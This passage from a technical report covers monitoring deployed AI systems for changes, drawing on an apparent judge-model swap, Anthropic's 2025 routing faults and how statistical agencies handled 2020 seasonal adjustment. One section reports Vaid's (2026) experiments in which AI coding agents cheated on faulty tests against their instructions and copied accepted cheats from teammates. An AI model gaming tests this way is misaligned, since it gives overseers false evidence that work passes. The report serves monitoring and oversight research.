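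Monitoring needs a permanent check to catch unplanned changes. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* used Claude Sonnet 5 as a daily rater in September 2026 and also asked it each day for its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. The model usually answered January 2026, but on six days it answered August. On those days its comments were about 16% longer, it rated reforms as less contested and smaller in effect, and it scored presidential actions zero about twice as often.

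A model's account of its own training is weak evidence by itself. But on September 22, between two runs of days when the judge reported an August training cutoff, the reported cutoff returned to January, and comment length and contestedness returned to normal. The judge was probably a different model on the six days with the August cutoff. An operator who checked it only before and after the month would have found nothing wrong. Sending the judge a few hundred stored replies every day, mostly borderline ones, would have a good chance of catching a temporary swap like this.

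### Faults that affect part of the traffic

In August 2025, three faults at Anthropic degraded some of Claude's replies. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) dates the first to August 5, when the company's routing began sending 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version with a much longer context window. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change increased the share of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

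The other two faults began on August 25 and 26. One was a wrong setting on one type of server, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The other was a bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program for a particular chip, and it sometimes made the model drop its most likely next word. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the compiler bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that the different symptoms on different platforms produced "a confusing mix of reports".

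Anthropic opened the incident in the first week of September, a month after the first fault began, according to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). The company's evaluations had missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with the load change.

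An average over all requests would have done little to reveal the fault in early August. Suppose a similar fault triples the assistant's flag rate, from 2% to 6%, in 0.8% of requests. The overall rate rises by only 0.03 points. For an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the operator would need about 3 million scored replies on each side of the change, or four years of daily samples. If the fault affected 16% of requests, the overall rate would rise by 0.64 points, and a CUSUM chart would catch it within about a week. The real fault was that common only at its peak.

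The task becomes feasible if the operator records which server produced each reply. The affected servers contribute about 16 replies a day to the sample, and about 170 are enough to distinguish their 6% from the 2% on the other servers, which takes eleven days if the replies are independent. In Anthropic's case they weren't, because the routing was "sticky". Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later requests from the same conversation tended to go there too, which concentrated the harm. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, so the share of users affected would have looked much worse than the share of requests.

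Comparing servers on the same day has another advantage. If the system assigns requests to servers at random, all servers get the same mix of users, and a difference between them can't come from a change in traffic. An operator can create this situation deliberately by leaving a random 5% of users on the old version for a few weeks after an update. (Requests that the system routes by length or customer would still need reweighting.)

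### The price of slicing

Monitoring each part of the traffic separately leaves less data for each chart and produces more false alarms, but it can detect a change in one part much sooner. Splitting the assistant's 2,000 daily replies into twenty equal groups gives each group 100 replies and two expected flags a day. If the flag rate doubles in one group, the overall chart takes about 140 days to detect the change. A CUSUM for counts on that group alone takes about seven days if it is set to allow one false alarm in a thousand days.

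But twenty such charts would together produce a false alarm every fifty days. Thresholds high enough to prevent that extend the delay to about eleven days, still far shorter than 140. The trade-off between false alarms and delay gets worse as the groups get smaller. With 200 groups of ten replies each, a doubling adds only one flag every five days.

Groups are therefore more useful when they are based on properties that a fault could depend on, such as server type, software version, platform, language and conversation length. The 2026 faults in Claude Code would have called for a split by idle time and effort setting, which few people would have thought of beforehand.

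*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that automatically searches for the group for which a model has become less accurate. In its example, a model predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another, but the gap may be much larger for some patients. The user first chooses the smallest group and the smallest loss worth an alarm, so that staff don't get used to ignoring trivial warnings. A pair of tests then checks whether any group at least that large has lost more than that amount, either because the mix of cases changed or because outcomes changed for similar cases. If so, a second round of tests looks for variables that could explain the loss. This round keeps every explanation that the data can't reject, so a small sample may leave the operator with a long list.

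### Agents that copy one another

AI agents that work in teams can change their behavior even when their weights, instructions and users stay the same, contrary to what this report has assumed so far. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents worked on programming problems that each had one faulty test. An agent could pass the faulty test only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer, and the instructions forbade cheating.

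When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a shared record of its teammates' work, with labels showing what an automatic check had accepted. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Part of that difference may come from the problems, since if one agent cheats on a problem, others probably will too. Vaid removed this confound in a separate experiment by planting the cheats. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

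The starting rate of 44% had a separate cause, a sentence telling agents that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. In another experiment, that sentence led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it and with an empty record. An operator who adds such a line to an agent's instructions has changed the system, even if the line looks like documentation.

Cheating also spread step by step. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheater in each network. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats on the first problem grew from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. On a flag-rate chart, this would look like drift. Agents who influence each other aren't independent observations, so 256 of them provide much less information about the model than 256 separate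 conversations.

An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. An operator who counts only accepted work would miss this.

The results varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The tasks were all programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so it isn't clear how often this happens in ordinary use. The automatic detector also changed during the study. In the first experiment, only 78% of the submissions it flagged were cheats, but after a revision at least 99% were. Vaid had AI readers confirm every flag, but a monitor that relied on the raw flags would have shown measured cheating fall by about a fifth with no change in behaviour, assuming the revised detector found the same real cheats.

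Testing a single agent on fixed questions would not reveal any of this, because an agent working alone keeps cheating at its old rate. A better check is to give new agents the same tasks with an empty shared record. In Vaid's experiments, agents cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation if they had seen a cheat accepted, and on 32% if they hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39%. If clearing the record and restarting the conversations lowers the rate, the cause was probably what the agents had been reading.

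### Observations and their likely sources

Several sources can change in the same week, so the operator should check every row of this table even after finding a match.

| Observation | Likely source |
|---|---|
| The shares of request types change, but the flag rate within each type doesn't | Users |
| The rise is confined to requests unlike any in the baseline | New uses, for which the baseline gives no normal rate |
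| Rates rise within request types, but replies to the fixed questions don't change | Riskier requests within each type, or a part of the product that the questions don't reach |
| Replies to the fixed questions change, and stored replies keep their labels | The system |
| Stored replies get different labels | The scorer |
| The score falls, but people reading the replies find the content as good as before | A new answer format that the scorer handles badly |
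| One server type, version or platform differs from the others on the same day | A fault in part of the system |
| Agents in teams change, while a lone agent with an empty record doesn't | Copying among agents |

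## How statistical agencies protected their seasonal factors in 2020

Finding the source of a change can take weeks. If the operator's software automatically adds new readings to the baseline during that time, the change begins to alter the baseline used to judge it. Statistical agencies had this problem with thousands of economic series in March 2020, when lockdowns closed shops and put millions of people out of work. The baselines at risk were seasonal factors, the estimates they use to remove calendar effects from figures on jobs, sales and output.

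Raw economic figures are easy to misread without seasonal adjustment. US construction firms employed 242,000 fewer people in January 2019 than in December 2018, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Construction employment drops every January because of the weather. This drop was smaller than usual, so the seasonally adjusted figure rose by 50,000.

### How seasonal adjustment works

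Agencies treat each series as a combination of a trend, a seasonal part and an irregular part. The trend is the underlying level, the seasonal part recurs at the same time every year, and the irregular part is everything else, from strikes to sampling error. Seasonal adjustment removes the seasonal part and leaves the other two.

The US, the UK, Ireland and New Zealand all use X-13ARIMA-SEATS, a program from the US Census Bureau. Its X-11 method estimates the seasonal part with moving averages:

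1. Average the readings over the twelve months around each month. Every window contains each calendar month once, so the seasonal effects roughly cancel and the average approximates the trend.
2. Divide each reading by the trend. A ratio of 1.02 for April 2018 means that the figure was 2% above the trend that month.
3. Average the April ratios from neighbouring years to get April's seasonal factor, and do the same for the other months.
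4. Divide each reading by its factor, then repeat the steps with a better estimate of the trend.

An extreme month distorts the seasonal factors in the third step. A common setting averages seven Aprils, with most of the weight on the middle ones. The newest April has no later Aprils to average with, so the program uses the latest four and gives the newest 28% of the weight. The newest April also gets 25% of the weight in the factor for the April one year earlier, 15% for two years earlier, and 7% for three years earlier.

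Suppose a series has a steady trend of 100 and a value of 102 every April, until a lockdown cuts the April 2020 value to 50. The table shows what happens if nobody intervenes and the trend estimate stays at 100.

| April of | Raw figure | Factor, distorted by 2020 | Adjusted figure | Adjusted figure with the old factor of 1.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 102 | 0.99 | 104 | 100 |
| 2018 | 102 | 0.94 | 108 | 100 |
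| 2019 | 102 | 0.89 | 115 | 100 |
| 2020 | 50 | 0.87 | 57 | 49 |

The distorted factors understate the collapse and create a false boom in April 2019. If the agency kept using the factor of 0.87, an ordinary April in 2021 would also look like a boom.

The real program spreads the damage differently, because its trend estimate absorbs part of the fall. Whiting and Zhang (2020) explain in *Seasonal adjustment throughout periods of significant disruption and uncertainty* that X-11 also automatically replaces very unusual ratios with milder ones. That safeguard wasn't enough for New Zealand's statistics agency. In a statement published by Scoop as *Update On COVID-19 And Seasonal Adjustment*, the agency says that the standard method put too much of the shock into the seasonal and trend parts. Without a correction, this would have caused large revisions to earlier years.

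### Factors set in advance and factors re-estimated every month

For its price indexes and Employment Cost Index, BLS projects seasonal factors once a year from past data. It set the factors at the beginning of 2020 and used them all year, so the pandemic could not affect them. For employment, unemployment and job openings, it uses concurrent adjustment, which re-estimates the factors every month from all the data up to the latest reading.

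Concurrent adjustment responds sooner when seasonal patterns change, for example when schools close earlier for the summer or online shopping changes the delivery business. But it can also absorb a one-off event into the seasonal pattern. In normal times, BLS rarely had to intervene except for events such as hurricanes.

An AI operator faces the same choice between a fixed baseline and one that updates daily. The experience of 2020 supports fixing the baseline during a disruption, but fixed factors can still give wrong results. The weekly counts of new unemployment benefit claims, the most widely criticised US figures of that year, also used factors projected in advance.

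### What went wrong with the weekly claims

A seasonal factor can be multiplicative or additive. Suppose claims normally run at 220,000 a week, and are 10% lower in one particular week of the year. The multiplicative version divides that week's raw count by 0.90, and the additive version adds 22,000. For a raw count of 198,000, both give 220,000. If the raw count jumps to one million, they no longer agree:

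$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{0.90} \approx 1{,}111{,}000 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1{,}000{,}000 + 22{,}000 = 1{,}022{,}000.$$

The multiplicative version assumes that layoffs caused by the pandemic also dip by 10% in that week. That is hard to justify, because the regular swings in claims come from events such as Christmas and the summer shutdowns of car factories, whose effects don't grow in proportion to pandemic layoffs. Agencies normally prefer multiplicative factors because seasonal swings tend to grow with an economy and percentages are easy to interpret.

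A Bloomberg report in Auto Finance News says that at one point in March the adjusted figure was more than 851,000 above the raw one. The problem continued into the summer. Between the weeks ending August 8 and August 15, the raw count rose by 51,000 while the adjusted figure rose by 133,000, to 1,104,000, so more than half of the reported rise came from the adjustment.

The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* for August 27, 2020 gives 821,591 raw weekly claims and a seasonally adjusted figure of 1,006,000. The adjustment added about 184,000 claims, compared with 38,000 in the same week of 2019. Adding 38,000 again would have given an adjusted figure of about 860,000.

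In that release the Department announced it would switch to additive factors the next week. BLS, which calculates the factors for the Department, had recommended the change. Monsell (2021), in *Time Series Responses to the COVID-19 Pandemic at BLS*, explains part of the delay. Two economists had warned in April that the multiplicative method was failing and advised their colleagues to look at the raw data. But the agency's program for weekly series couldn't calculate additive factors, so Monsell had to rewrite it. BLS supplied the new factors in August.

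The switch to additive factors then produced a misleading figure. In the Department of Labor release of September 3, adjusted claims fell by 130,000, to 881,000, while raw claims rose by 7,591. The Department had calculated the new figure with additive factors but left the previous week's figure, calculated with multiplicative ones, unchanged until its annual revision. Haver Analytics' *New Seasonal Adjustment Complicates U.S. State Claims Data* calls this a break in the series and calculates that, with a consistent method, adjusted claims would have risen. Anyone who read only the headline figure would have wrongly concluded that the labour market had improved sharply that week, though the raw counts in the same release were enough to correct that impression.

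BLS also switched most series from its household survey and its survey of job openings to additive factors, without waiting for the usual year-end review. Monsell describes a simulation of what multiplicative factors could have done to the unemployment figures. With a lasting rise of about 20 million unemployed people, multiplicative adjustment moved the monthly figure by 1 to 2 million, compared with a typical 400,000 over the previous ten years. The actual rise in April 2020 was 15.9 million.

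Additive factors can fail when a series collapses instead of rising. Suppose a country usually gets 20,000 more visitors in January than in an average month. If only 5,000 arrive because the border is closed, additive adjustment gives −15,000 visitors. Eurostat's *Guidance on time series treatment in the context of the COVID-19 crisis* (2020) advises agencies to change the method if such results occur.

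### Five ways to describe a shock

To keep a shock out of the factors, statisticians use the regression stage of X-13ARIMA-SEATS, which comes before the moving averages. It fits a model of the form

$$y_t = \sum_i \beta_i x_{it} + z_t,$$

where $y_t$ is the reading, or its logarithm if the adjustment is multiplicative. Each $x_{it}$ describes the shape of an unusual event over time, and $\beta_i$ is its estimated size. The remainder $z_t$ follows an ARIMA model, which predicts each reading from recent ones and from the same season in earlier years. The program subtracts the estimated events, calculates the seasonal factors from what is left, and then puts the events back into the adjusted series. The collapse of April 2020 thus remains visible in the published figures without affecting the factor for April.

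The shapes are called interventions. The table shows five of them for a monthly series that falls 40 points below its expected value.

| Intervention | Effect in the first three months | Part that receives the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier: one unusual reading | −40, 0, 0 | Irregular |
| Temporary change: a jump that fades | −40, −28, −20 | Irregular |
| Level shift: a jump that lasts | −40, −40, −40 | Trend |
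| Ramp: a move to a new level over several months | −13, −27, −40 | Trend |
| Seasonal outlier: a new effect for one calendar month | −40, about 0, about 0, and −40 again a year later | Seasonal |

The temporary change loses 30% of its remaining size each month, which is the program's usual rate. Ramps can also be curved, so that the change speeds up or slows down.

In the first month, the additive outlier, the temporary change and the level shift have the same $x$, which is zero for every earlier month and one for the latest. They fit the data equally well, so no statistical test can distinguish them. The second reading starts to separate them, since their predicted effects are then 0, −28 and −40 respectively. If ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, one more reading will usually rule out the additive outlier or the level shift, though a temporary change may take longer to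 identify. Telling an additive outlier from a seasonal one takes a full year, because their main difference appears only when the same month recurs.

Agencies provisionally labelled the latest reading an additive outlier. *Seasonal adjustment of Irish official statistics during the COVID-19 crisis*, a paper from Ireland's Central Statistics Office, explains why a wrong label often does little harm. The adjusted figure includes both the trend and the irregular part, so moving a shock from one to the other hardly changes it. Keeping the shock out of the seasonal part matters much more.

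Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, advised against using a seasonal outlier at that stage because it would imply that a similar outbreak occurs every year. This was a judgement about the outbreak itself, since a seasonal outlier and an additive outlier fit a single reading about equally well.

### What the agencies did during 2020

Eurostat published its guidance on March 26, before most agencies had any figures for March. It told agencies to forecast each series from data that excluded the crisis months and measure how far the new readings departed from normal. They should then treat the first affected reading as at least an additive outlier and review that classification as more data arrived. Eurostat recommended combining statistical tests with economic information, but considered fully automatic detection acceptable. Another valid option was to use factors projected from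 earlier data, as BLS did for prices.

| Agency | Main treatment in 2020 |
|---|---|
| BLS, price series | Kept the factors set at the start of the year |
| BLS, national household survey | Tested each new reading as an additive outlier and switched affected series to additive factors |
| BLS, local unemployment | Used level shifts over a series of months |
| Ireland | Started with an additive outlier, then tested whether a level shift or temporary change fitted better |
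| New Zealand | Used additive outliers for unusual readings |
| UK | Reviewed the settings of its series regularly and changed them where this improved the results |

Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) followed the guidance closely. It moved most of its seasonal adjustment to a small central team, which could check each series against lockdown dates. The team tested the latest reading as an additive outlier and kept the outlier term if its t-statistic (the estimated effect divided by its standard error) was above about 2. When the next reading arrived, the team tested whether a level shift or a temporary change should replace the outlier.

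Hotels and restaurants had downward level shifts in March and April, then upward ones in June, July and August as restrictions eased. The October restrictions appeared as an additive outlier because October was then the latest month. Retail trade had only three level shifts, in April, May and June. March showed no significant effect, and sales stayed above their earlier level after June.

Construction was more ambiguous because output fell in the second quarter and partly recovered in the third. The CSO could describe this with one temporary change, or with a level shift in the second quarter and an outlier in the third. The CSO chose the temporary change, partly because that required only one term, and planned to review the decision when fourth-quarter data arrived.

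The recovery in new car registrations from May to September looked like five level shifts in a row. The CSO replaced them with a single curved ramp, steep at first and then flatter, which fitted slightly better. Neither a straight ramp nor one that grew steeper was significant.

BLS used additive outliers for its national series, which treat each month's disruption as separate, and level shifts for its local series, which treat the changes as lasting. If every month from March to the latest one gets its own term, both methods fit the data equally well and produce the same seasonal factors, because an additive outlier is a level shift followed by an equal shift back. The methods differ once statisticians drop terms. Irish retail trade needed no new level shifts after June, so its later readings could inform the seasonal factors again. With additive outliers, a lasting change needs another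 term every month, and none of those months contributes to the factors.

The local series also needed a method that could run on many series at once. In *Adapting the Seasonal Adjustment of Local Area Unemployment Statistics*, Tiller, Oh and Liu used 421 local series to compare automated ways of choosing the type and order of the interventions. They say the main difficulty is preventing distortion while making efficient use of the new data. Early in a pandemic, there is little data on how long it will last or how its effects will develop.

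New Zealand treated the disruption in the June quarter as an abrupt shock that belonged in the irregular component. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2020) published more general plans in early May. It said that large shocks must not distort the estimates of seasonal effects, and promised regular reviews in line with international guidance. Haarmann (2022), in *Seasonal adjustment*, reports that the Bank of England cut back its routine annual reviews to make time to assess the pandemic's effects.

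Australia's statistics agency was more cautious about declaring a lasting change. In October 2020, Whiting and Zhang proposed waiting for three readings before adding a level shift and at least three years before accepting an abrupt change in the seasonal pattern, unless outside information made the change nearly certain. They also proposed using projected seasonal factors while the disruption lasted. The agency had already suspended most of its published trend series because trend estimates, unlike seasonally adjusted figures, depend heavily on whether the latest shock will last.

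If the seasonal pattern really has changed, waiting leaves the adjusted figures erratic for longer, and the agency eventually has to revise more of them. Declaring a change too early can be worse for users, who may see a figure revised in one direction and then back again. Whiting and Zhang's preference for waiting seems reasonable for official statistics. An AI operator who suspects a dangerous fault can withdraw the update immediately but still wait for more evidence before changing the baseline.

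### Too few outliers, or too many

If an agency treats too few readings as outliers, the shock distorts its seasonal factors. Whiting and Zhang illustrate the size of this error with an invented quarterly series that falls steeply in 2020 and recovers unevenly. They adjusted it once with three level shifts and once with every quarter of 2020 and 2021 marked as an outlier. The resulting seasonal factors differed by about half a percentage point at most. That is small compared with the collapse but similar to the UK's normal quarterly growth of about 0.4% (Benford, 2026, *How we adjust GDP to remove seasonal effects*). An error of this size could therefore change whether the economy appears to grow or shrink in a quiet year.

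Marking too many outliers throws away information. An additive outlier fits its reading exactly, so that month no longer influences the seasonal factors. BLS notes that concurrent adjustment then behaves much like projected factors. If the seasonal pattern changes during the disruption, the agency won't learn about it from the readings it has excluded.

A low threshold also flags ordinary noise as outliers. The household survey has 163 adjusted series, and BLS kept any outlier with a t-statistic above 2 or below -2. In an uneventful month, about 5% of the series, or roughly eight, would exceed that threshold by chance. The number of outliers peaked in April 2020 and then declined. BLS raised the threshold to 3.32 early in 2021, when normal readings had become more likely.

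In the weekly claims series, the estimates of normal claims became less certain the longer the exclusions continued. BLS gave every week of the pandemic its own additive outlier, which made 46 in a row by the fifth week of 2021. The size of each outlier is the difference between actual claims and the model's estimate of claims without a pandemic. Each excluded week pushed that estimate further beyond the last usable data. The standard error rose from about 22,000 claims for the first outlier to 236,000 for the last, by which point the model gave little information about what a normal week would have looked like.

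The right threshold for detecting an outlier depends on whether the analyst already knows the date of the event. Automatic outlier detection usually requires a t-statistic near 4 because it searches the whole series for events at unknown dates. The CSO could use 2 because the government had announced when businesses would close. Econometricians likewise set a lower threshold for a break at a known date than for one they find by searching.

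### Applying this to an AI monitor

The easiest practice to copy is protecting the baseline before deciding what the shock is. Suppose the assistant's flag rate averages 1.5% over seven Saturdays, then reaches 4.5% on the eighth. If the operator's software includes that reading, the Saturday average rises to about 1.9%. The next ordinary Saturday will then look 0.4 points too low, and a real rise of 0.4 points will look normal. The operator should therefore keep the old average of 1.5% for now and mark the new reading as a provisional outlier.

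This protection works even if the operator doesn't yet know whether the system, the users or the scorer caused the unusual reading. The agencies faced similar uncertainty, because the pandemic disrupted their measurements as well as the economy. In the UK, interviewers stopped surveying travellers in mid-March, and price collectors could no longer rely on shop visits, which normally supplied prices for about 45% of the consumer price basket. An outlier term keeps the combined effect out of the seasonal factors, even before anyone has investigated the causes.

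The label needs a review date, or a lasting change could stay labeled an "outlier" indefinitely. For a daily monitor, a week is a sensible first interval because it includes each day of the week once. By then a single bad day should be easy to distinguish from a large level shift, though a shift of 0.4 points will take longer to confirm.

The operator must also decide whether the weekly pattern is additive or multiplicative. The assistant's normal flag rate is 2.2% on weekdays and 1.5% at weekends, averaging 2.0%, so the multiplicative factors are 1.10 and 0.75, and the additive ones are +0.2 and −0.5 percentage points. The table shows two faults that each raise the average flag rate to 6%.

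| Effect of the fault | Raw rate on weekdays and weekends | Multiplicative adjustment | Additive adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 4 points every day | 6.2%, 5.5% | 5.6%, 7.3% | 6.0%, 6.0% |
| Triples the rate every day | 6.6%, 4.5% | 6.0%, 6.0% | 6.4%, 5.0% |

Choosing the wrong method makes the adjusted rate appear to jump or drop every Saturday. A fault that wrongly flags a fixed share of all replies would have roughly the first effect. A fault that makes the assistant handle risky requests worse would be closer to the second, since there are fewer such requests at weekends. The first full week after a change this large will usually show which effect applies. For a rise of only 0.4 points, the two methods differ by less than 0.2 points, which is small compared with the daily noise.

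Operators should also show the raw rate next to the adjusted one and record the factors used. The claims release of September 3 was misleading, but readers could correct for this by comparing the raw and adjusted columns. An operator can avoid such a break in the series by recalculating earlier readings on the day the method changes. Statistical agencies are reluctant to revise old figures often because governments and markets have already acted on them, but internal dashboards don't have this constraint.

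The agencies knew the cause and date of the disruption, a large advantage that AI operators usually lack. To check its retail figures for April, the CSO could consult government closure orders, card spending, retailers' websites and the number of people receiving pandemic payments. Someone monitoring a model through an API may not even know that the provider has changed anything. An operator who has to search for the date of a change will find about three false outliers in sixty ordinary days if the threshold is 2. Raising the threshold to about 3.3 keeps the chance of finding any false outlier near 5%.

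The agencies could also rule out a seasonal explanation because they knew the cause was a lockdown and had no reason to expect one every March. The assistant's operator can't rule out a recurring pattern so easily, because a high Saturday may be the first of many if families have just started using the product. Marking it as a one-off is still the safer first step, but the operator should check the next Saturday before deciding.

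The CSO's second advantage was a long history. The Irish retail series began in 2005 and the car series in 1998, so the CSO had data from many normal Aprils before April 2020. The operator of an AI assistant launched in March has no data from earlier school holidays. If the assistant's flag rate changes during its first school holidays, the operator may mistake a yearly pattern for a regime change.

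AI operators, however, can learn a new weekly pattern much faster than the agencies could learn a new seasonal one. UK seasonal patterns changed after the pandemic, and Benford estimates that the methods need three to five years of data to establish a new pattern. A daily monitor collects three to five examples of each weekday in about a month. Four Saturdays give the Saturday average to within about 0.2 points, if they are independent and the daily standard deviation is still 0.40.

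A disruption can change the weekly pattern as well as the level. *Challenges and Recent Developments in the Seasonal Adjustment of Daily Time Series* reports a noticeable shock to the day-of-the-week pattern in German electricity use at the start of the pandemic. If false alarms recur on the same days of the week, the weekday factors are probably out of date.

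## Rebuilding the baseline after a confirmed change

Suppose the assistant's flag rate has settled at 2.4%, up from 2.0%, and the operator knows why. The live chart would raise an alarm about every ten days if it still used the old average. The operator can keep the old baseline, mask the disturbed period, shift the average while keeping the weekly pattern, or build a new baseline from new data.

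Whether to reset the baseline depends partly on whether the company accepts the new behaviour. If an update made the assistant worse and the company plans to fix it, the operator should keep the 2.0% baseline and leave the alarm open, because a reset would define the faulty behaviour as normal.

| Finding | What to do with the baseline |
|---|---|
| A single bad day, or a fault that the company still has to repair | Keep it |
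| A repaired fault, with readings back at the old level | Mask the days of the fault and resume the old baseline |
| An accepted change in the average, with the same weekly pattern | Shift the average and keep the pattern |
| A new mix of requests, with the same flag rate for each type | Recalculate the average from the old rates and the new mix |
| A new scorer | Convert the average, using replies that both scorers have labelled |
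| A use of the product with no counterpart in the old data | Start again for that part of the traffic |

When the traffic mix or the scorer changes, the operator can calculate the new average without waiting for new readings. In the earlier example where medical questions grew to 35% of traffic, applying the old flag rates to the new mix gives an average of 2.4%. In the example of the replaced judge, the new judge adds 0.4 percentage points on the 10,000 stored replies, with a standard error of 0.11. Measuring the new level that precisely from live readings would take about forty days if thirty days of readings carry as much information as ten independent days.

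Masking a period is valid only if the old system has come back. A company that used Claude Code could mask data from March 4 to April 20, 2026, and return to a baseline from late February for people who stayed on Opus 4.6. It would need a new baseline for people who moved to Opus 4.7, which was released on April 16.

### How much old data to keep

Just after a change, the operator has many readings from the old regime and few from the new one. Including some of the old readings makes the estimate of the new average steadier but pulls it towards the old average.

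Suppose there are $n_1$ readings before the break and $n_2$ after it, all independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the average has moved by $\Delta$. The new readings alone give an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n_2$. Pooling everything reduces the random part to $\sigma^2/(n_1+n_2)$ but adds a bias, because a share $n_1/(n_1+n_2)$ of the readings is off by $\Delta$. Pooling is better if

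$$\left(\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}\right)^2\Delta^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n_1+n_2}<\frac{\sigma^2}{n_2},$$

which simplifies to

$$|\Delta|<\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}.$$

For 60 old readings and 10 new ones, the limit is 0.34 standard deviations, or 0.14 points for the assistant. If thirty days of readings contain only ten days' worth of information, the limit rises to about 0.24 points.

The right-hand side is the standard error of the difference between the two averages. A break at a known date has to reach about two standard errors for a test to detect it, so a detected shift is probably too large for pooling. But an undetected shift can also be too large. A test usually misses a shift of one and a half standard errors, yet pooling across it still makes the estimate worse.

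The operator could also keep only the latest $m$ old readings. Minimising the same expected error gives

$$m=\frac{n_2}{2n_2\Delta^2/\sigma^2-1},$$

or all the old readings if the denominator is zero or negative. The table shows the result for ten new readings.

| Rise in the flag rate | Old readings to keep | Typical error with them | Typical error without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 40 | 0.10 points | 0.13 points |
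| 0.2 points | 2 or 3 | 0.12 points | 0.13 points |
| 0.4 points | 0 or 1 | 0.13 points | 0.13 points |

Readings from before a shift help noticeably only when the shift is too small to confirm. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, study the same trade-off in regression models used for forecasting and show that including data from before a break can be optimal. In practice, the operator knows neither the size nor the exact date of the break. *Model Instability and Choice of Observation Window* proposes a reversed CUSUM, which works backwards from the newest reading to decide where the window should start. The best window depends on the size of the break and how long ago it happened, so the operator should recalculate it as new readings arrive.

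Two weeks of new data contain four weekend days and ten weekdays, enough to estimate the gap between weekend and weekday values to within about 0.24 points. Eight weeks of old data give it to within 0.12. Replacing the old gap with the new one therefore improves the estimate only if the true gap has changed by more than about 0.2 points. Unless there is a reason to expect a change that large, it is better to keep the old weekly pattern and apply it to the new level.

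### How the American repairs turned out

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had to make these choices for thousands of series after 2020. It reviews its employment series once a year, using ten years of data to revise the last five years of adjusted figures, and keeps the model settings fixed between reviews. In the 2020 review, marking outliers did not fully protect the older figures. BLS illustrates the problem using March, when employment normally grows by 500,000 to 600,000 for seasonal reasons.

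| Estimated seasonal gain in jobs | Published before the review | Ordinary review | Review in two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 528,000 | 442,000 | 507,000 |
| March 2020 | 360,000 | 471,000 | 667,000 |

The ordinary review would have carried part of the pandemic's weakness back into the figures for 2019 and earlier years. BLS therefore ran the adjustment twice. It used the run on pre-pandemic data for the figures up to February 2020, and the run on the whole record for those from March onward.

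The two runs protected the history well, but the change from February to March 2020 compares a level from one run with a level from the other. This probably explains why the March 2020 gain of 667,000 is above the usual range. The adjusted job loss for that month became 1,683,000, compared with 1,487,000 in the ordinary review. An AI operator who joins two baselines should likewise be suspicious of any comparison between them.

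A year later, BLS had enough data to drop the second run. For each series, it compared a model that used only additive outliers with one that could also use other types, such as level shifts. It kept the model that scored better on a corrected version of Akaike's criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra terms. The model with more outlier types was better for 48% of the 4,918 series overall, but for 68% of the series that count all employees and only about a third of those on hours and earnings. Similarly, one kind of repair may not suit all of an AI operator's charts for refusals, flags and complaints.

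For prices, a real seasonal pattern could have seemed to disappear. The Bureau of Labor Statistics seasonally adjusts a price series only if it passes tests of seasonality, one of which requires an F-statistic of at least 7. The table shows what happened to the producer price of gasoline, which fell by 53% in April 2020.

| Producer price of gasoline | April factor | F-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Data to 2019 | 105.5 | 17.8 |
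| Data to 2020, no repair | 96.0 | 3.1 |
| Data to 2020, with repair | 101.7 | 13.9 |

Without a repair, data from one spring would have changed April from a month of seasonally high prices to one of seasonally low prices, and the series would have failed the F-test. BLS modeled the collapse and rebound as two ramps, removed them, and estimated the seasonal factors from the remaining data. The April factor was still nearly four points below its old value, so unless the seasonal pattern had really weakened, the repair removed only part of the distortion.

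More than 1,500 price series were eligible for adjustment, too many to model individually, so BLS normally repairs only those with a large weight in the main indexes. It relaxed that rule for 2020 and repaired 68 consumer series, up from 32 the year before, and 76 producer series, up from 41. BLS concluded that the repairs had worked. The average revision to the monthly change in consumer prices was 0.059 percentage points, compared with 0.046 to 0.058 in the previous three reviews, and the revision for producer prices was slightly smaller than usual.

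Small revisions are weaker evidence than BLS suggests. They show that the new factors are close to the old ones, but an agency that never updated its factors would have no revisions. If the pandemic changed when people fly or buy cars, a repair that restores the 2019 pattern is wrong for 2021.

### The dispute over seasonal echoes

Part of a shock can remain in seasonal factors for years, an effect economists call a seasonal echo. In the 2007–09 recession, American job losses were heaviest from November 2008 to March 2009. Part of this collapse entered the seasonal factors as a "normal" winter decline, so ordinary employment in later winters looked unusually strong.

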